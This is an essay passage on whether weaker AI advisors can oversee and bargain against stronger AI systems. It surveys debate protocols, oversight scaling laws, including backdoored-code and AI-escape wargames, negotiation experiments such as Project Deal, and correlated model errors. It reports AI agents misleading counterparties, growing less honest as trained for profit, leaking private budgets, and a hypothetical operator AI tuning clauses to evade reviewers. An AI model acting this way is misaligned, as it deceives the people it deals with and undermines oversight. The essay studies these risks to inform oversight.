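Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the error falls to about a hundredth. The prover cannot gain from a flaw it cannot find, whereas in the earlier kind of debate the honest critic would have lost because of it.

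The tradeoff is that some true arguments lose. An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ times ε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A sixth of all the studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, and ρ works out at 4. A 1% doubt about each study therefore adds at most 4% to the doubt about the conclusion. An argument that needs all of its 200 steps to hold has a ρ of 200, and in the worst case a 1% doubt about each step makes it worthless. The protocol rejects all such arguments because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

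The estimator in the theorem also needs computation that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims the prover offers at a time. This factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. For a decomposition d levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and there are five levels. A real judge's errors could easily outweigh a margin that small.

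For the town, the most important condition is the estimator's strength. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest estimator can compete with the prover if it has somewhat more computing than the prover uses, and their construction lets it consult the prover's abilities at every step. The protocol therefore helps a weak judge who has a strong estimator, but it does not enable a weak advisor to match the operator's AI.

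Their July 2026 version also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In response, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods of this type. That seems right for contracts. The protocol gives a judge good grounds for rejecting a fragile argument, but the council would still not know whether the tariff was fair.

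### What happened when weaker models judged

Two 2024 experiments, by Khan and others and by Kenton and others, produced the first clearly encouraging results for debate with language models. Both found that a judge's accuracy can improve when it interacts with a stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) then studied how the outcome changes as the capability gap between judge and model grows, using Elo ratings, which come from chess, to measure the gap.

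The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each will win. A player rated D points below its opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) chance of winning, which is about 24% when D is 200 and 9% when D is 400. So if a checker with 400 points less general ability than its opponent wins much more than 9% of the time, the task itself favours the checker.

Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop a misbehaving opponent, and fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability. The table gives the guard's predicted chance of success against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

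| Game | What the guard has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one secret enemy through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden flaw in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. It is far above the other results only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Backdoor Code and Wargames are only slightly above the 9% benchmark, and Mafia is a little higher. All four figures are extrapolations to a 400-point gap, because the models in the study, none newer than early 2025, spanned only 274 points.

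The figures already include the benefit of working in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In a game that favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 gives a 24% chance of success at each step and about 6% overall, which is worse than a single attempt. Stages help only when the game favours the guard. A council would therefore need to know whether contract review favours the guard before using a small trusted model to check a medium one and the medium one to check a large one.

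Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to a contract with a trap in it. The attacker had to alter a program so that it passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong result on one input the attacker chose, much as the pump clause does nothing until the index crosses the threshold. Stronger attackers produced more working backdoors, but the guards were no more likely to miss a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it. Even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest guards. These results are more encouraging than the 10% in the table, though Engels and colleagues warn that their backdoors were often obvious to a human reader and that real attacks are spread over many files.

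*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested when a critic helps a weak judge, using code and logic tasks whose answers a program could verify. The baseline was consultancy, in which a single strong model argues its case to the judge. Adding a critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In two pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge, and the debate made no difference. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking of their own once a critic joined, and relied on its word instead. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

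This suggests a procedure that would take the town few resources. The advisor should first work through the contract by itself. It should then take a list of objections from one strong critic and check each against the text.

Very weak judges may do better with a less adversarial method than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two stronger models worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge reviewed the consensus they reached. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models, the weakest judge gained 6.3% on average over debate, while two stronger judges lost 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper suggests that weak judges find an agreed chain of reasoning easier to verify than a debate between two skilled advocates. I would be wary of using this method in a negotiation, where one of the two models belongs to the operator and has its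 own incentive to reach a consensus.

The council could also judge the debates itself. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, and more than 40 with language models as judges, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people more reliably than it helped the weaker models. Its effect also varied between models. In one condition GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall could be chance (p = 0.068). A town cannot assume that an advisor that reads contracts well will also judge debates well. It would have to test the advisor on debates whose right answers the town already knows.

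### Which clauses the advisor could certify

For the council's purposes, the advisor can certify a claim only after verifying it, not just finding it plausible. A weaker advisor could divide the work on the water contract roughly as follows.

| Clause or claim | What a weaker advisor can do | Certify? |
|---|---|---|
| The tariff table adds up to the stated total | Add it up again | Yes |
| The payment for ending the contract early follows the stated formula | Run sample figures through the formula | Yes |
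| The index would have passed the threshold in only two of the last 20 years | Recompute the index from past records | Yes, if the records come from someone other than the operator |
| The demand forecast justifies the tariff | Vary each assumption, alone and together, and rerun the forecast | Only if the result barely moves |
| No other clause gives the operator the pumps | Search the text and check a stronger critic's objections | No, but it can report what the search covered |
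| The operator will use its right to revise the index fairly | Nothing, since this depends on the operator's later choices | No |

The forecast is the hardest of these to classify. An advisor that couldn't build such a forecast can still rerun it with slightly different assumptions, which is a rough version of the stability test. If a small change in expected rainfall doubles the tariff the town ought to pay, the advisor should say that the forecast does not support the tariff, even if it can't find an error in the forecast. But the test covers only the assumptions in the forecast. If the operator left out its plan for the reservoir, the result could still look stable.

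An advisor that refuses to certify a clause doesn't have to advise the council to reject it. It can ask the operator to redraft the clause so that it becomes checkable. The contract could fix the formula for 20 years, or require a council vote to change it, and could take the rainfall figures from a public gauge. The best redraft would limit the damage, because a weak advisor can often verify a limit when it could not verify a forecast. If the operator had to return the pumps within 30 days whatever the index showed, and could not take them again that year, the advisor could work out the longest time the town might be without them, without knowing anything about the reservoir.

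The town will lose some good contracts under a strict policy of this kind. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write down an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. An honest operator may therefore have excellent reasons for its threshold but be unable to put them in a form the town's advisor can check. The council might reasonably take the operator's word on a small purchase that the town could undo next month, but it should probably accept losing a few good offers when control of the town's water for 20 years is at stake.

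## What happens when the weaker agent does the bargaining

An advisor that can check every line of the tariff table may still settle for too high a tariff. The council cannot rerun the negotiation with a better advisor to see what it would have paid. Researchers can repeat a negotiation with different agents, and since 2025 several groups have had stronger and weaker AI agents bargain with each other. Most measure how the agents divide the surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. If the town would pay up to $5 million a year for its water and the operator would accept $4 million, the surplus is $1 million, and a price of $4.8 million gives the operator 80% of it.

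### Project Deal

The experiment closest to ordinary life is Anthropic's Project Deal, which ran for a week in December 2025 at the company's San Francisco office. Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack.

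Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants could watch two of the markets, but they did not know which one was real or how the markets differed. The real one used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and swapped them.

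Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could compare the same person's results under both. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price, or an eighth of the $20 mean.

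Some individual differences were much larger. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer in two of the markets, for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

Anthropic points out that the price estimates may overstate the model's effect on the price. The agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities, which would still leave the person with the weaker agent poorer.

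### Why the losers could not tell

After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favored neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus had made for them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

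Anthropic says it did not design the experiment to explain this, but the set-up suggests some reasons. Someone selling a broken bicycle has only a rough idea of what it is worth, so $38 and $65 could both seem reasonable. An owner whose bicycle sells for $38 does not find out that the same buyer would have paid $65. Reading the transcript of the negotiation would not help much, because it does not show what price the agent could have got.

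Participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, which should have made a loss easier to spot, but their agents had bought and sold different things in each market, so the rankings reflected taste as well as price. Someone whose agent bought a snowboard in one market and a pile of books in another would probably have ranked those markets by which purchase they preferred. The sums were also small. In the real market, the average person was party to about five deals, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, a weaker agent would have cost them about $13 in total.

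The survey was also too small to show that people noticed nothing. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A preference of 17 to 11 is what one might expect if people had noticed a little. A safer conclusion is that people's satisfaction was a poor guide to how well their agents had done.

The council would have even less evidence, since it would see one contract instead of four. Confirming that the advisor was honest wouldn't help either. Nothing suggests that Haiku was disloyal or misreported a deal, but it got worse prices, and its owners saw no reason to complain.

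The experiment has clear limits. Both models came from one developer, most of the goods were cheap, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would see each other again at work. One of them told Claude he wanted people to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive, and it expects companies might give their agents quite different incentives.

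### Losses in other markets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over more expensive items. They collected real list prices for 100 electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and had GPT-4o estimate what each had cost the seller. They gave the buyer's agent a budget and the seller's agent the cost, and neither agent could see the other's figure. Nine models played against each other in both roles.

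The cost of the capability gap was estimated from 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing compared. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers, acted for both buyer and seller. Replacing it with GPT-3.5 raised the sale price by about 2% when GPT-3.5 was the buyer and lowered it by 14% when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Because profit is only part of the sale price, the seller's profit fell by a larger percentage.

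*When LLM Agents Negotiate* paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in a simulated supply chain. Only the buyer's agent was told whether demand was high or low, and the two agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. This table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

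The stronger model did better in both roles. As a seller, it did so by holding out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds compared with GPT-5-mini's 2.03. When the two models bargained with each other, they always reached a deal, and the total surplus was about as large as when each model played itself, so the negotiations would have seemed successful to an onlooker.

The three experiments disagree about which side suffers more from having a weaker agent.

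| Experiment | Stronger and weaker agent | Cost of the weaker buyer | Cost of the weaker seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | $2.45 an item | $2.68 an item |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 | 2% of the price | 14% of the price |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini | 2.7 points of the surplus | 14.4 points of the surplus |

In two of the experiments, a weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer. If this holds generally, it is good news for the town, which is buying. But it did not happen in Project Deal, where the same people were buying and selling, and none of the experiments establishes the cause. Even a two per cent loss on a 20-year water contract would be a lot of money.

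Weak agents made cruder mistakes too. Zhu and colleagues set some budgets below the seller's cost, so the buyer's agent should have walked away. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8%. When budgets were generous, several models told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to keep it private unless they had to reveal it. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer's agent sometimes paid more than the list price. Even without such leaks, agents with large budgets bargained less hard. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom.

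These models are old now, and the worst errors are becoming rarer. Most of the loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which do not reason step by step before they answer. Getting a good price, however, is harder than keeping to a limit.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied how the division of gains changes as models improve. They ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models, using Elo ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to measure general ability. As the models became more capable, the parties gained more in total, but the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. The shift from fair to exploitative play fell within the range of today's leading models. A more capable agent may therefore increase the total value of a deal and still leave the other side worse off.

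The size of the effect depended on the game. Agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget, and outcomes were more stable across gaps in ability in the treaty game than in the other two. This is mildly encouraging for a country in the position Shulman described, negotiating with the leader in AI, though a real treaty has terms that no game includes. Extra reasoning time did not reliably improve a model's bargaining, and in the supply-chain study it made GPT-5.2 quicker to agree without changing the split. If the operator and the town's council rent the same model, the operator's ability to run it for longer may matter less in haggling than in studying the contract.

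### Why a higher-ranked model may bargain worse

The council can't simply pick the best model it can afford from a general ranking, because different companies' models bargain quite differently. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, models bargained with copies of themselves, and buyers took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen figure is high partly because those models resisted so little as sellers.

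This became costly when the companies' top models bargained with each other. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. Swapping which company's model bought and which sold moved the split by 7 to 18 points, comparable to the 17-point gap between the most extreme results among the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings. The researchers conclude that a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than its capability rank. Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits, and Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs and respond passively. The differences between companies persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language does not explain them. It is unknown what in the models' training does.

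When models bargain with each other, a good result may be due to a poor opponent. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this by having 13 models each bargain 1,800 times with the same computer program, whose price limits and rules the researchers had set. Almost every model closed nearly all the possible deals, but among those that closed at least 97%, their share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. Claude Opus 4.6 got the largest share, 69.4%, ahead of its successor Opus 4.7 with 66.0% and GPT-5.5 with 60.6%. Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did as well as Gemini-3.1-Pro. GPT-4o-mini, which missed nearly half the possible deals, got 18.9%. A simple rule that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer got 38.7%.

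A council could use a test like this before hiring an advisor. It should look at the surplus the advisor obtains rather than the rate of agreement, because an advisor that always reaches a deal may be accepting poor terms.

Training for the task can make up for a lot of general ability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to bargain as a buyer over 802 products. Its reward was the share of the surplus it captured, with a heavy penalty for offering more than its budget. Before training, it opened with offers close to the most it could pay. It then learned to open very low, which at first led mostly to deadlocks, and later to combine low openings with concessions and persuasion. The trained model captured more surplus than leading models over ten times its size,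 and did well against stronger and more hostile sellers than it had met in training.

The town might therefore do better with a small specialist model than with a famous general one. But the operator negotiates such contracts all the time and could train a specialist more easily. The trained buyer had also learned only to haggle over consumer goods, against a seller that could never sell below cost.

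### Agents that know the other side's position

The council might hope to make up for a weaker advisor by giving it good information about the operator. In theory this should help a great deal, because a side that knows the other's limit can hold out for a price close to it.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that the less informed language model took more of the surplus. The agents bargained over groceries such as rice and cooking oil, and in some trials one agent knew both sides' price limits while the other knew only its own limit and the range in which its opponent's lay. When the seller had the extra information, the buyer took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, depending on the model. When the buyer had it, the seller took between 62% and 68%. The less informed agent tended to open with an ambitious price, and the better informed one conceded towards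 it.

The informed agents lost out despite making misleading claims. A language model that judged the transcripts gave them about 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The rules may partly explain this result, since both sides made offers at the same time and deals took place at the midpoint, which rewards an extreme offer as long as the other side gives way. Each model also played only against itself, so the experiment measures a gap in information, not in ability.

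An operator or a town would be unwise to count on such clumsiness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to maximise its profit. A trained buyer moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the surplus. With one training method, a trained seller pushed the average price above the most its untrained opponent was supposed to pay, so the buyer lost money on the typical deal. Honesty ratings fell as profits rose, by 0.35 points for a trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for a trained seller, although nobody had rewarded the models for misleading anyone. When the researchers trained both sides together, the offers became aggressive but the messages stayed bland, so a council reading the messages might have noticed nothing unusual.

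Information might be more useful to an agent when it can trade several terms instead of only the price. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, 2026) tested this with a car sale that had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. A skilled negotiator with such a list would concede terms that matter to the other side but matter little to their own, and ask for something valuable in return.

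The agents understood the lists and, in their written reasoning, identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when only the seller had the list, the seller's result fell by 0.044 on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal, and the buyer's rose by 0.069. Sellers used the information mainly to give buyers what they wanted, and those that gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a higher price in return. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

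Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making agents write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted for it. The offers became tidier, but the deals were no more efficient, and among agents with full information the failure rate of negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. These results come from two 2025 models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, but newer models show a similar weakness. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of its opponent's position at every round, it closed only 1% of the gap to ideal play.

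For the town, this means an advisor that is good at explaining what the operator wants may not be equally good at bargaining. It could tell the council exactly why the operator wants the pump clause, then concede the clause in the negotiation and get nothing in return. The council could guard against this by having the advisor report what it has learned and letting people decide what the town should get in exchange.

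### What instructions can change

Principals can't easily change how capable their advisor is, but they can change what they tell it to do. In Project Deal, some participants wanted a friendly agent and others wanted a tough one, with one asking it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the participants' interviews and mark who had asked for aggression. Sellers who had done so got about $6 more for their items, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the advantage was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggression paid no less than other buyers. The agents were not ignoring their instructions, since one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck at its owner's request.

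The supply-chain study appears to contradict this. A line in the prompt about patience had the strongest influence on the split, accounting for 90% of the variation that the study's design could explain.

In that experiment, an agent's patience was its discount factor, δ, which multiplied its payoff from a deal for every extra round of bargaining. An agent with a δ of 0.9 lost 10% of its payoff by waiting one round, while an agent with a δ of 0.4 lost 60%. Each agent knew the other's δ as well as its own.

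The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out in 1982 what this does to bargaining when the two sides take turns to make offers. Suppose you open. The other side will accept any offer that is as good as what it could get by refusing and making its own offer next round, after the discount. If it would get a share y by opening, you have to offer it δ₂y, where δ₂ is its discount factor, and you keep x = 1 − δ₂y. The same reasoning from its side gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives you

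x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If your δ is 0.9 and the other side's is 0.4, you keep about 94%. With the values swapped, you keep about 16%, even though you still make the first offer.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, patience shifted how the models split the surplus in the direction theory predicts, but by less. Patient buyers facing impatient sellers took 70.9% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in the experiment's theoretical benchmark. Impatient buyers facing patient sellers took 40.2%, compared with about 13% in the benchmark.

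The two findings are compatible. Asking an agent to be aggressive in Project Deal changed the tone of its messages, but not its goods, its price limits or what it could gain by waiting. A low discount factor, by contrast, gave an agent a reason to settle quickly, and its opponent knew this. Project Deal's comparison between aggressive and friendly participants was also less controlled, because people chose their own instructions.

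The 90% is patience's share of the variation that four factors explained together: patience, the model's tier, the buyer's type of demand and who opened. These factors explained only about 15% of all the variation in how individual deals divided the surplus, so patience accounted for roughly 14% of the total and the model's tier for about 1%.

In several of these experiments, outcomes changed when a number changed. Higher asking prices went with higher sale prices in Project Deal, opening prices pulled final prices towards them in the car sales, and larger budgets made buyers' agents less demanding. But Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies also affected how their agents performed. A full written strategy gives an agent much more to work with than a request to be tough.

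The town should probably give its advisor an ambitious opening figure and a firm limit, and keep the rest of its finances out of the prompt. It is less clear what the town should tell the advisor about its patience. When the principal lost little by waiting, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt understated the principal's patience, partly because they otherwise haggled for too long. As sellers, all nine models did best, on average, when the prompt gave the true figure. In the experiment, each agent was also told its opponent's patience, which no operator can expect a town to disclose. But the operator can find out when the town's present water contract ends, and if that is in six weeks, changing the prompt won't let the town wait longer. The council would gain more by extending the contract for a year before it starts to bargain.

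### Larger gaps and misleading terms

None of these experiments has a counterparty far more capable than the advisor. Opus and Haiku belong to the same generation of models, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini nearly do. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 are further apart, but a person could follow everything either of them did. The games with more than 30 models suggest that the weaker side would lose more if the gap were wider, but they don't show how much more, or whether a much stronger agent would find ways to gain that these games don't allow.

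The agents also bargained over terms that the researchers had already defined. They could argue about a price or choose a warranty from a list of three, but they could not write a clause. They misled each other mostly about how low or high they could go, and those claims had no effect after the sale. By contrast, the operator's AI drafted 400 pages before the town's advisor made its first offer. Each agent in the experiments also started with clear price limits or a formula for what its side wanted, whereas the council has no formula for how much it would mind losing the pumps in the summer of year 14.

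In a negotiation over price alone, an agent that respects its limit can cost its principal no more than the surplus. If the advisor agrees to $5 million a year when the operator would have taken $4 million, the town overpays by $1 million a year but stays within its limit. The possible loss from the pump clause has no such cap. The advisor might get 2% off the tariff by accepting a looser definition of the index, and an experiment that measured only the price would record this as good bargaining.

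## Advisors that share the counterparty's blind spots

Even a skilled and loyal advisor may make the same mistake about the index as the operator's AI and approve the pump clause. This would be an example of correlated error, the tendency of two systems to fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Neither the advisor's average test score nor an investigation of who pays its maker will reveal this tendency.

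The operator's AI may also exploit the advisor's blind spots deliberately. It could draft 50 versions of the pump clause, test each one on the models that towns usually use, and keep a version that none of them flags. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about many institutions relying on one algorithm, considers the objection that a single algorithm is easier to game, but finds that considerations of this kind count both for and against relying on one. For contracts, the danger is still a conjecture, since most measurements of correlated error come from exam questions that were not designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

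### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two advisors each miss 20% of harmful clauses. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. Out of 100 harmful clauses, the first advisor misses 20 and the second catches 16 of those.

If their errors are correlated, the chance that both miss the clause is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each advisor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means the errors are independent, and a ρ of 1 means the advisors always miss the same clauses. With a ρ of 0.5, both miss the clause 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the time. The second advisor now catches only 8 of the 20 clauses that the first one missed, so the town gets half the protection for the same fee.

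Correlation also makes agreement between advisors less reassuring. Suppose 30% of such contracts contain a harmful clause, and neither advisor ever raises a false alarm. A clean report from one advisor lowers the risk from 30% to about 8%. A second clean report lowers it to 1.7% if the advisors' errors are independent, but only to 4.9% if their correlation is 0.5. A council that wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate its risk by a factor of almost three.

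Hiring more advisors helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula in which n judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten advisors provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of advisors provides more than two would. Hossain and colleagues warn that the formula describes the amount of independent evidence and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

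With three or more advisors, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three advisors each miss 20% of harmful clauses, and every pair misses 4% together, as independent advisors would. All three might never miss the same clause, or they might all miss the same 4% of clauses. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

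### Both wrong, or both giving the same wrong answer

Two advisors can misread the pump clause in different ways. If one thinks the index measures neglected pumps and the other thinks it measures the price of electricity, their disagreement gives the council a reason to look further. The council gets no such warning if both advisors make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this second kind of agreement. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% in the first collection and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if models had chosen at random among the wrong options. Random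 choice is a weak baseline, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

These percentages cover only cases where both models failed, so they don't measure how often both fail. If the town's two advisors misread the same 12 clauses in 100 and gave the same wrong reading of 60% of those, the council would get identical mistakes on about seven clauses and different mistakes on about five. It would notice the differences only if it had asked for explanations, because two advisors who merely report finding nothing harmful give the same answer whatever each has misunderstood. The council should ask each advisor separately to explain what every important clause does and work through an example, such as the dates on which the index would have passed the threshold in the last 20 years.

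Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put both kinds of similarity into one measure. They compare how often two models choose the same option with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

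Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After they controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

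An advisor could treat the operator's AI in much the same way. If the operator's AI explains why the threshold is reasonable, a similar advisor may find the explanation convincing, even though it is loyal to the town, because it would have reasoned the same way.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Language models might fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two collections that Kim and colleagues had used (Garg worked on both papers). When a statistical model accounted for each question's difficulty and each language model's ability, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative.

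But they had to estimate difficulty from which questions the models got wrong. If every model shares a blind spot, questions in it look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated to each other, because the method treated their shared mistakes as difficulty. The similarity appeared only after they added models from other companies. In the larger and more varied collection, the models still fell into two clusters that seemed to follow who had built them and how. Jo and colleagues conclude that this collection shows some real similarity, and that the smaller collection can't settle the question.

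The dispute doesn't affect the town's immediate risk, since a clause that both advisors miss does the same damage whatever the reason, but it matters a lot for the remedy. The council can hire an advisor from another company if the two advisors miss the pump clause because of how one company trains its models, but changing companies wouldn't help if the clause is hard for every language model.

### Whether errors converge as models improve

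Both 2025 studies found that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and they found little sign that harder questions explained the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for whether models shared a company or architecture.

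Among newer models, the more accurate ones also seem to make more similar errors. Hossain and colleagues had language models choose the better of two answers on a test called RewardBench. Five small models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adjusting for how hard each question was for the small models made almost no difference. This counts against the explanation that the models err together because some questions are harder than others, although the questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for Claude Opus 5.

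Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, also found links between the errors of leading models from different companies. They tested whether pairs of models, drawn from a set of 18, failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict. They also tested whether, when both models failed, they chose the same wrong answer more often than its popularity would predict. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models whose wrong answers matched unusually often.

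Better models can make the town safer even as they make a second advisor less useful. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, divides errors into those that all models share and those that belong to one model, and assumes that progress removes the second kind faster. Suppose every current model overlooks the same 5% of harmful clauses, and each independently misses 15% of the rest. One advisor then misses about 19% of harmful clauses, and two together miss 7%. If progress cuts the independent errors from 15% to 2%, one advisor misses 6.9% and two miss 5%. The second advisor then catches about a quarter of the harmful clauses the first one misses, down from nearly two thirds.

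### Where the similarity comes from

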